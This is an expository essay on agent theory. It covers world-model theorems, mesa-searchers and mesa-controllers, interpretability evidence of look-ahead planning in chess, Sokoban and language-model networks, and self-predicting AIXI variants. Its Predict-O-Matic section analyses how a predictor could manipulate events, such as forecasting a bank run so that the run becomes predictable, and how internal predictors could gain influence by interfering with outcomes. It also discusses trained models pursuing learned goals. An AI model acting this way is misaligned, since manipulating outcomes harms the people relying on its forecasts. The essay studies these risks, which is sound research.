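With p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07, and at n = 10,001 it is about 0.007. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one has to encode an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. At n = 1,001, its bound is about 0.065. The bound is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times p, so an agent could meet the competence condition without having learned that the event is possible.

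The assumptions are fairly strong. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

They also prove that the theorem does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. Suppose an agent must always bring about some state on the next step, and does so as well as possible. If it presses the left button when told to turn on a light, the left button must be at least as likely to work as the right one. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1, so an observer cannot put a useful bound on either from the agent's choice. The hot-tub thermostat is even further from the theorem's conditions, because it has one fixed target and responds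 only to the present temperature.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using varying amounts of experience from random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The observer's procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the worst-case assumption is stronger than it needs to be, although a 20-state environment is very small.

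If the theorem carries over to embedded agents, it also limits what they can do. Emmy has no room for an accurate model of her whole world, so she couldn't come close to the best possible performance on every deep goal. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about strong AI, that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. But their agent is dualistic, and they don't prove the result for an embedded one.

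### Chance, averages and hidden states

The theorem's proof relies on the agent making definite choices, but Cifuentes extended the result to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. The example with ten attempts shows why this limit is needed. An agent that tosses a coin for its opening move has an overall success rate of at least half the best possible, whatever the true probability is, so it can achieve a δ of one half while knowing nothing about that probability. When δ is lower, the agent has to favour the more likely result whenever the gap between the probabilities is wide, and its preferences again reveal the probabilities.

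Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals at which the agent must be competent. The original theorem requires competence at all goals of depth n, and their number grows doubly exponentially with n. Cifuentes's version needs only goals with two alternatives, whose number grows singly exponentially, and its error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. Richens and colleagues had already noted that their own proof used only a small subset of the goals.

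Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the worst case with an average. The argument treats each choice as a bet on whether something will happen. Suppose the likelier side of the bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent backs the wrong side with probability q. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

q × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the likelier side wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75q. An agent that bets on the wrong side 10% of the time then wins 74% of its bets instead of 80%, a regret of 7.5%. If the likelier side wins 51% of the time, an agent that always bets on the wrong side has a regret of just 4%. An observer can therefore infer from low average regret that an agent is right about most of the clear cases in the test, but can infer almost nothing about the close ones.

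From this, Nayebi derived a bound on the average error of a recovered model:

average error ≤ t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term of order 1/n

In this bound, n is the number of attempts in each bet, and t and c depend on how clear a case has to be before it counts. If a case counts when the likelier side has at least a 75% chance, t is about 1.73 and c is 2/3. With an average regret of 2% and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.05. Unlike the worst-case bound, it doesn't shrink to zero as the goals get deeper. Because c is always below 1, it stays above the average regret however large n is. An agent can have low average regret and still be badly wrong about a few transitions if it is right about the rest.

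Nayebi's method also covers agents that can't see the whole state of the world, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Such an agent has to remember what it has seen. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end is unlocked 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. An agent that remembers which way it came can make the better bet on the door in each corridor. An agent whose memory is the same in both has to make the same bet in both, or choose at random with the same probabilities. If it is equally likely to be in either corridor, its average regret is 37.5% whatever it does. An agent with low regret therefore can't have a memory that merges situations in which different bets are clearly right.

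Bets at even odds show only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not, because the right bet is the same at 60% as at 90%. To find the probability, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. The walker faces this kind of choice when she doesn't know in advance how much she will mind the rain. If an agent chooses perfectly between the event and ten evenly spaced lotteries, an observer can recover its probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05. With a single lottery at even odds, the bound on the error is 0.5, which is no better than guessing one half every time.

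### What a recoverable model leaves open

All these results depend on the range of goals. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes the problem precise for agents that are competent at some goals but not others. Where the competence assumption fails, one can construct a false model of the environment under which the same policy would still count as competent, so someone who observes only the policy can't tell that model from the true one.

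An observer can learn much less about the environment from an agent with a single goal. Richens and colleagues' observer has to give the same agent one goal after another, which is impossible with a missile that only chases heat. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that a single optimal policy can reveal n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, for any reward that isn't the same everywhere. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Even if taking a given action in a given state always led to the same next state, a complete description of the environment would take about 432 bits, because each of the 100 pairs of state and action could lead to any of 20 states. An agent can therefore be optimal for one goal while its policy provides only about a tenth of the information in a full model.

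Some agents do not receive their goal as a separate input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that earlier theorems show how to find an agent's model from the way its policy changes when the stated task changes. The paper considers an agent that sees only its own history, so any knowledge it has of the world must be in its memory.

Even where an observer can recover a full model, the agent need not have a separate part that represents one. An agent could work from an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and every goal. It would meet Richens and colleagues' conditions perfectly, and an observer could calculate every transition probability from its choices, but the table would contain only actions, not probabilities. The table is in a sense the model in another notation, since the information is all there. But the agent couldn't use it for a goal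 that isn't in the table without first doing the observer's calculation, and handling new goals is much of the reason for having a model. For anything larger than a toy world, the table would be impossibly big, so a real agent would need something more compact, and a reusable model is an obvious candidate. Wentworth's bottleneck argument supports this guess, but Richens and colleagues' theorem can't prove it because the theorem doesn't depend on the agent's size.

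The recovered model might also differ from the one the agent uses. Richens and colleagues recover how the environment actually behaves, assuming that the agent does well in it. If the agent does well only in the world as it believes it to be, the same procedure recovers its beliefs, including any mistakes. The procedure would recover, from the heating program whose wires an electrician had swapped, a world in which the heating switch warms the room.

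Nayebi shows that a model of this kind also doesn't determine counterfactuals. Suppose two buttons each open a door half of the time. An agent presses the left one and the door stays shut. If a hidden coin flip makes both buttons work or both fail, the right button would have failed too. If the flip instead makes exactly one of them work, the right button would have opened the door. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so even an agent that knows them perfectly can't infer from them what would have happened.

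None of these theorems shows that an agent searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. In the row of five positions, the best policy for jumping from an end to the middle may be to go left every time, and an agent can follow that rule without comparing anything. So an agent could satisfy every condition in this literature and still not be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal search.

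The theorems about world models put no limit on memory or computing time, so they leave out the effort needed to choose well. For chess endings with few pieces, programmers have computed perfect play in advance and stored the results in tables. A program that consults these tables does almost no searching during the game, because the computer that built them already did the work. Nobody can store such a table for the whole of chess. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* made a similar point about Demski's missile. He accepted that a fixed formula might steer it to a target, but said he would be somewhat surprised if one could also pick out a good target and evade countermeasures. He presented this as an intuition, and noted that some game-playing networks did well without any built-in search. If he is right, it is because memory and computing time are limited in practice.

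## Whether trained neural networks search or control

Training a network is usually a selection process, because only the final weights matter. But the finished network often has to control something, such as a robot arm or one side of a chess game. Some networks do this well even though nobody built a search into them. Either training has produced a search inside them or they manage without one. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an essay in the series that introduced the mesa-optimiser, gives a reason to expect that they manage without one. Developers usually use far more computing power to train a network than to run it, so it makes sense for the training algorithm to do most of the optimising and leave behind well-tuned heuristics. The essay names Go, chess and shogi as exceptions.

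### Mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers

In 2020 Demski named the two possibilities mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers. A mesa-searcher is a trained model that pursues an objective by internally running an optimisation algorithm, such as a planner. This is the standard mesa-optimiser. A mesa-controller is a trained model that steers effectively towards an objective by any means. It might work like a very good thermostat or have memorised a stock of effective moves. Under Demski's restated definitions in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, every mesa-searcher is also a mesa-controller.

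Richard Ngo pointed out that the broader term then covers any highly competent policy. A commenter suggested saying "competent policy" instead, and noting where necessary that some competent policies search. Demski responded by excluding totally myopic systems. A question-answering system concerned only with its current answer may be very capable, and its answers may be wrong, but it isn't steering the world toward any outcome. He admitted that he didn't know exactly how to define "totally myopic".

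Demski wanted a broad term for two reasons. First, if a searcher and a non-searcher are equally effective at pursuing a bad objective, they are equally worrying. Second, search has no clear boundary, as the two programs for finding the lowest point of a curve showed. He described a continuum from brute force to repeated halving (which still tries possibilities, but far fewer), then direct calculation, and finally lookup tables. He proposed that the term cover the whole continuum.

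One objection is that a network that doesn't search is unlikely to memorise excellent strategies for a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. Demski replied that a realistic network would have to compress its strategies, and might do so by storing knowledge of a goal separately from knowledge of the world and combining the two by calculation. The guided missile in *Selection vs Control* works this way.

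The maze with red doors shows why the separation matters. Suppose a network stores a separate habit for each of a hundred mazes. In new mazes, these habits will probably fail in a hundred unrelated ways. If the network instead stores "go to red things" once and uses it everywhere, it will go wrong in the same direction every time. Demski accepted that, on this argument, an explicitly represented goal might be the critical feature, but he still thought the aim should be to prevent mesa-control in general. The argument seems strong to me, and it is a reason to focus less on whether a network searches and more on whether it has a goal that somebody could find and read.

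Demski also discussed mesa-learning, in which a trained network goes on learning after its weights are fixed. A network trained on many different slot-machine problems can try both machines in a new pair and settle on the better one, keeping its record of the payoffs in temporary activations. Demski at first called such results significant evidence that mesa-optimisers are common. One reader objected that any good policy must respond to what it observes, so this is no more surprising than a network that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is. Demski later said the results were only a small amount of evidence. The slot-machine case does not require a search, because a fixed rule such as "try each arm 100 times, then stay with the leader" would produce the same behaviour.

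### Working out an answer or recalling one

Optimisers can also be classified by when they optimise. A direct optimiser works out the best action each time it has to choose. An amortised optimiser applies a function from situations to actions that it has already learned, usually from past solutions. The term "amortised" is borrowed from accounting because the effort of learning is spread over many later decisions.

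The walker with the umbrella is a direct optimiser if she calculates two expected utilities every morning. After enough mornings, she might notice that she always takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half, and stop calculating. This saves her time, but the rule may no longer suit her if her preferences change. With the second set of utilities from the earlier example, she would still take the umbrella at a 60% chance of rain if she followed the rule, but would leave it at home if she recalculated.

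A direct optimiser can improve its choice by spending longer on it, while an amortised one generally needs more or better training examples. When its objective or model changes, a direct optimiser can also do something it has never done before, which is useful if the objective is right but dangerous otherwise. An amortised optimiser stays closer to its past behaviour because it relies on a learned function. In practice the two are ends of a spectrum, and people use both.

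An amortised optimiser may still contain search, because "amortised" only describes where its answers came from. The learned function might work through future moves as it computes an answer. The best-studied example is a chess network trained to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier network had run.

### Looking for the third move in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through its 15 layers. Even without the tree search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

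In one chess position used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the checkmate. To find such positions, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500.

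Leela keeps a separate set of internal activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test squares individually. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, such as one with an added piece. They then copied one square's activations at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much the odds of the correct move fell. A large drop means that those activations held information the network needed.

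Copying in the tenth layer at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That reduction would lower a probability of 50% to 13%, and one of 90% to about 58%. Copying at the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. One head often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Cutting only this connection, out of the head's 4,096 connections between pairs of squares, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about the consequences of the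 third move, which reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

A probe, a small classifier trained to read the network's activations, predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random weights. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the copying and cutting experiments are stronger evidence.

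These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show how often it does so, because the researchers picked positions where looking ahead was likely to matter. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and said they hadn't tested whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

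Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that question and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it represents more than one possible sequence of moves, which the earlier study had not shown. How far and how widely the network looks depends heavily on the position. However, a network can represent two sequences without scoring them and choosing the higher-scoring one.

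A network's look-ahead may also fail to determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the right solution and then loses it, to see whether the look-ahead breaks down or continues but is overridden. It attributes the failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead. If so, finding a search in a network isn't enough to predict its behaviour, because other parts of the network may override the search.

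### Plans that an experimenter can change

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game fully a control problem, and hard to play without thinking ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in world model or planning algorithm. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly to its own earlier activations. It makes three such passes before every move.

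The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used only the picture of the board. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it couldn't have computed the moves itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

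Next, the researchers tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activations along the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. If the arrows are the plan, the player should now take the long route.

| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
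|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of patterns, tested on 200 levels made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The results with random patterns varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The effect of the real patterns is still clear for the player's route. For the box's route, it is convincing in the third layer but much less so in the first.

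When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the network had 15 more passes, and its internal arrows came closer to the moves the player later made. The extra time also lets the network solve more levels, and during training this benefit appeared at about the same time as the arrows. The gain in solved levels suggests that the plans improved, whereas the closer match alone might only mean that the network was settling on a plan, good or bad, because the probes' score measures agreement with the network's own later behaviour.

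Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three. It consists of examples in which the network replaces an attractive but blocked route with a longer one, or changes which box it will push to which target. These examples look like evaluation, but other processes might also produce them.

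Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly filled this gap by working out some of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores planned pushes in what the researchers call path channels. High activation at a square in the channel for "right" means a box on that square will be pushed to the right. Learned connections between channels encode how each push changes a box's position and extend a plan step by step, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. At an obstacle, the activation becomes negative. The same connections carry the negative value back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

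The theorems about world models left open whether a capable agent has an identifiable part that represents a world model. Here the researchers identified connections that form part of one. The negative values are also the closest thing to an explicit evaluation in any of these experiments, but marking a route as blocked is less than scoring complete routes against an objective and choosing the best.

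Language models can plan as well, at least over a line of verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes an experiment on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and examined its activations before it wrote the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were already active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote towards that word instead. The model had therefore represented the line's ending in advance and used it to choose the earlier words. The experiment didn't identify a step that scored the two rhymes.

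To be an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network must compare several options and evaluate them explicitly, not just represent a future.

| | Represents a future | Has several options | Evaluates them explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Jenner and colleagues | yes | not tested | not shown |
| Chess, Cruz | yes | yes | not shown |
| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | yes | in examples | suggested by examples |
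| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | yes | yes | partly, by marking obstacles |
| Rhymes, Anthropic | yes | two rhymes | not shown |

The Sokoban network comes closest, and one could reasonably argue that it qualifies, since it builds its plans backwards from the targets, which are its goal. I don't think the evidence is quite strong enough to show this, but it already makes it hard to maintain that networks trained without a planner are only collections of reflexes.

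### A grandmaster with one second to move

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which predates all of these experiments, argues that researchers shouldn't expect to find a tidy search module. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. She has no time to work through variations, so she relies on heuristics. Because she developed these through years of working through variations at leisure, her move approximates the result of a search. On this view, networks contain a messy stack of such heuristics with some search-like steps mixed in, and mesa-optimisation increases gradually from one generation of models to the next.

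The main argument against search is that a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps before producing an output. To run an algorithm that repeats the same step many times, the network would need a separate copy of that step in each of many layers, and heuristics would probably use that space better.

One of the post's testable predictions concerns the knapsack problem, in which the task is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 and are worth 7. A natural heuristic takes the item with the most value per unit of weight first. That leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is 9, while the best choice is the other two, for 14. A standard exact method solves the problem for each smaller limit in turn and builds on those answers. The post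 predicts that a trained network will use heuristics with some aspects of the exact method, but won't rediscover it. One commenter expected that any network with more layers than the weight limit would rediscover it, since it would have enough steps.

The post also extends its prediction to networks that play chess or solve mazes. The evidence from Leela is mixed. Its look-ahead varies with the position, which fits the prediction, but Cruz found similar mechanisms for moves at different distances in the future, which looks more like a repeated step than a set of unrelated tricks. The Sokoban network is a poor test because it is recurrent and can reuse the same layers many times, so the argument about space hardly applies. The post acknowledges that its conclusions would need rethinking for such networks.

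### Predictions that change what they predict

A network can optimise well in one respect and not at all in another. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski discussed training that improves a system's predictions without optimising their effects on the world. A weather forecaster, for example, should become more accurate by adjusting her forecasts, not by changing the weather. Demski was puzzled that some learning systems so naturally optimise in this limited way, and wanted to know when they could be relied on to do so.

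His Predict-O-Matic story is about how a machine that predicts everything for everyone could fail. An intern points out that once everybody uses the machine, its predictions will shape events. If it predicts that shares will fall, people will sell and make them fall. Several predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so something has to determine which one it gives.

Suppose the machine publishes a probability p of a run on a bank. Customers react to the forecast, so the true chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The machine's penalty is the squared error of its forecast, which is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't.

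Ordinary training by gradient descent takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast a little towards it. The forecast comes to rest where it matches the true chance, which is at p = 0.5. There the average penalty is 0.25. But if we include the effect of the announcement on the customers, the average penalty is

0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

The expected penalty is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.1 at p = 0 and p = 1. A machine that optimised through its own influence would therefore announce that a run was either impossible or certain. Neither forecast is accurate, since the true chances are 10% and 90%, but both make the outcome more predictable. Because the two forecasts have the same expected penalty, the machine would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

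The restraint in the first case comes from how training assigns credit, which ignores what would have happened if the machine had announced something else. That restraint would disappear if the developers instead put several versions of the machine into use, each with its own customers, and kept the one with the lowest penalty. A version that always announced 0 or 1 would beat the honest one, even though no version intended to manipulate anybody. The disputed question of whether gradient descent counts as selection therefore matters in practice here, because selection by real-world results rewards a prediction's effects, while a gradient calculated with the outcomes held fixed doesn't.

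Training only on stored records also removes the direct reward for influence, because a forecast can't change events that have already happened. But it doesn't guarantee that a machine that has learned its own objective won't try to influence events. If the Predict-O-Matic were a mesa-searcher whose objective was to be accurate over the coming year, it could work out that announcing a bank run would make one easier to predict.

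Demski's story also raises the possibility that the parts of the machine might behave like traders in a prediction market. A trader can make money by predicting an event correctly, or by betting on it and then bringing it about. Suppose the machine contains many small predictors and gives more weight to those that do well, multiplying each one's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. An honest predictor gives each event in a series a 50% chance. A rival influences the machine's advice on other subjects in ways that raise the chance to 90%, and predicts 90%. If nine out of ten events happen, the rival's weight grows by a factor of about 40 relative to the honest predictor's. The advantage lasts only until the honest predictor learns to expect the interference, but by then the rival may have much more influence over what the machine announces.

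## Planning around a later self that may fail

The Predict-O-Matic has to predict events that depend on its own announcements. An agent that plans several steps ahead has a related problem, because it has to predict its own later actions. Most planning methods avoid this by selecting a whole plan and assuming the agent will carry out every step. But a controller acts one step at a time, and when a later step comes, it may be unable or unwilling to take it.

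### Two ways to value a puzzle

Suppose an agent has to choose between a safe option, which pays 0.6, and a risky one. If it takes the risky option, it will later face a locked box. The four-digit code is the answer to a mathematical puzzle printed on the lid, and the agent gets one try. The right code pays 1 and any other code pays nothing.

Backward induction, the standard way to select a plan, starts at the last step and works back. At the box, the agent can enter any of 10,000 codes, and the best one yields 1. The risky option is therefore worth 1 at the first step, so the agent takes it. This is a mistake if the agent is bad at puzzles, because taking the maximum over codes gives the box the value of the best code the agent could enter, whether or not the agent will enter it.

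Standard planning can handle a randomly chosen hidden code. It averages over the possible codes before choosing a guess, so a single guess is worth 1/10,000. But the answer to a puzzle follows logically from the wording on the lid. Ordinary probability theory requires an agent that knows the wording to be certain of everything that follows from it, so the theory cannot represent an agent that is bad at arithmetic.

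The alternative is to predict what the later self will do. If it will solve the puzzle with probability p, the risky option is worth p. This planner maximises over its present choice and averages over its later ones. Suppose it doesn't know p, but thinks 0.2 and 0.9 equally likely. The average is 0.55, so it takes the safe option. Now offer it a test that costs 0.05 and reveals p. If p turns out to be 0.9 it will take the risky option, and otherwise the safe one, so the test is worth

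0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.70

The first planner would never pay for the test, because it already values the risky option at 1.

The figure of 0.70 still depends on the later self acting on the test result. If the agent expected to ignore the result and pick an option at random, taking the test would be worth only 0.525. A planner therefore has to decide, for each step, whether to assume the best choice or predict the actual one.

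So far the later self is unable to solve some puzzles. It might instead be able to solve any of them with an hour of dull work, but give up 80% of the time. The risky option is then worth 0.2, just as it is for an agent that can solve only a fifth of puzzles. The remedies differ, however. A penalty for giving up might help the second agent but not the first, while extra computing time might help the first but not the second. A planner that keeps only the number p has lost the information it needs to choose between them. (A later self may also be more capable than the planner, which makes its actions hard to predict at all.)

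### AIXI's maxima

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, assumes it will take the best action at every later step. It starts without knowing its environment, and its hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations and rewards come in. No computer could run it exactly, because it considers infinitely many programs.

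Write h for the history so far, a for an action and e for what AIXI perceives next, including a reward r. Let ξ(e | h, a) be the probability of e according to all the weighted hypotheses together. The value of an action is then

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r + γ × max Q(hae, a′)]

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, and the maximum over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q inside the brackets expands in the same way, so the full formula alternates between averages and maxima. The averages cover what the world might do and the maxima cover what AIXI will do. AIXI has probabilities for percepts but none for its own actions.

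AIXI itself has unlimited computing power and would solve the puzzle, so this becomes a problem only when somebody uses AIXI as a model for a physical machine. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would never learn to expect this, so after each accident it would go back in, still planning to behave properly.

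### Self-AIXI learns to predict itself

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an idealised version of AIXI that does have beliefs about its own actions. The aim was efficiency, since AIXI is a purely direct optimiser and plans afresh after every observation. Successful programs such as MuZero, which plays board games, amortise part of this work by training a network to predict the moves that planning would choose, then planning from those predictions. Self-AIXI amortises as much of the work as possible.

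Alongside its hypotheses about the environment, Self-AIXI keeps a weighted collection of policies that it might be following. Its actions are the evidence. Whenever it acts, it raises the weights of the policies that made that action likely. Averaging over the collection gives a prediction ζ(a′ | h) of its next action. Its values follow the same formula as AIXI's, except that

Σ ζ(a′ | hae) × Q(hae, a′)

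replaces the maximum, with the sum now running over the next actions. The only maximum left is over the present action, and Self-AIXI takes whichever one has the highest value.

The puzzle shows how the collection of policies learns. Suppose it contains two policies with equal weights, one that solves 90% of puzzles and one that solves 20%. If the agent sees itself solve a practice puzzle, the weight of the better policy rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the predicted chance of solving the next puzzle rises from 0.55 to 0.77. If it fails, the predicted chance falls to 0.28. A free practice puzzle would therefore raise the value of the whole decision from 0.6 to 0.695, compared with 0.75 for a free test that reveals the chance outright.

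Self-AIXI can also improve by predicting itself. The action it chooses is at least as good, by its own estimates, as the average of the actions it predicted. That action becomes part of its history, so it learns to predict actions of this quality. Its next estimates assume somewhat better behaviour later, and it improves on that behaviour in turn. Catt and colleagues compared simplified versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments, and Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two.

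Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, on two conditions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is in its collection, which they left to future work. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", concerns the value Self-AIXI would lose by later behaving as it predicts instead of as well as possible. This loss must not be much greater after an action it avoids than after the actions it takes.

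The second condition allows them to infer good planning from good single steps. Suppose that changing one action would gain less than β on average, and that the later loss is at most (1 + α) times as great after the worst action as after the usual ones. The total shortfall is then below

β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the bound is about 0.18. If α is above about 0.11, the bound no longer applies. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases, but don't prove it.

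Wyeth objects that the condition is hard to interpret and essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but it would much rather stay put than drown, and once in the water it could choose to sink. With the payoffs from the puzzle, staying is worth 0.6, swimming across 1 and drowning 0. If the agent predicts only a 55% chance that it will swim after jumping in, it stays. It would in fact swim every time, but it can't learn this because it never jumps.

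This agent loses 0.4 even though no single change of action looks better to it. The loss comes only from its wrong forecast, since its later self is able and willing to swim. A planner that selected both steps together would jump in and swim. But Wyeth points out that an agent built to plan that way couldn't allow for cases like the radioactive room, where its later actions really are out of its control.

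### When the agent is part of its own hypotheses

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues instead use hypotheses about whole universes, which cover both the agent and its surroundings, so an agent's action can be evidence about the rest of its universe. Suppose a robot knows that a second robot came from the same factory. The first robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to both being good at puzzles, 0.4 to both being bad, and 0.1 to each mixed case. With the same success rates as before, solving a practice puzzle raises its probability that the other robot is good from 0.5 to about 0.69. Self-AIXI would leave that probability at 0.5, because it doesn't use its own actions as evidence about its surroundings. The two approaches lead to the same behaviour if the prior treats the agent and its surroundings as independent.

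Meulemans and colleagues also describe planners between AIXI's method and Self-AIXI's. A k-step planner takes the best action at each of the next k steps and uses its self-predictions to value everything after that. A two-step planner correctly values the puzzle test at 0.70, because it maximises over taking the test and over the choice that follows, then averages over its attempts at the puzzle. But without a test, its second step is the code itself and it again values the risky option at 1, and no fixed k works for both cases.

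For an ideal agent that always plans k steps ahead when it acts, the choice of k matters less over time. Once its self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, planning k steps on top of those predictions amounts to planning 2k steps, and so on. Under additional assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues show that such an agent approaches optimal planning over an unlimited future, whatever the value of k. This can't help an agent that will still be unable to solve the puzzle when it reaches it.

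These agents can learn to predict themselves only if their hypotheses include the universe they are in, a condition known as a grain of truth. This is hard to meet because an agent's policy depends on its hypotheses, so adding the policy to the hypotheses may change the policy, which then has to be added as well. AIXI, for example, considers environments that programs can simulate, but no program can simulate AIXI, so an environment that contains another AIXI isn't among its hypotheses.

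One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold in the question. Mathematicians have proved that such oracles exist. Agents with access to one can include themselves among their hypotheses.

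Wyeth used a reflective oracle to define an agent that has joint beliefs about itself and the world. The agent chooses the present action it estimates to be best and predicts its later actions. If it is certain that its later self will keep choosing this way, even in situations it doesn't expect to reach, then every later action it predicts is the best one by its own estimates. Averaging over the predicted actions therefore gives the same value as taking the maximum, so an agent with complete self-trust plans as a Bayes-optimal agent would. The same method also allows the agent to predict that its later self will choose differently.

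A real agent would not trust itself completely, and Wyeth announced a theorem about agents that are nearly certain of following their actual policy. It stated that such an agent is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take.

The island example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its actual policy, which is to stay ashore but to swim if it is ever in the water. It gives the other 1% to a policy of jumping in and sinking. If it jumped, it would have to reject the first hypothesis, since an agent with that policy doesn't jump, and so it would be certain that it was going to sink. It therefore stays ashore, and the belief it held with 99% confidence is correct. A very small amount of distrust can be enough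 to deter the agent if all of it concerns actions the agent never takes.

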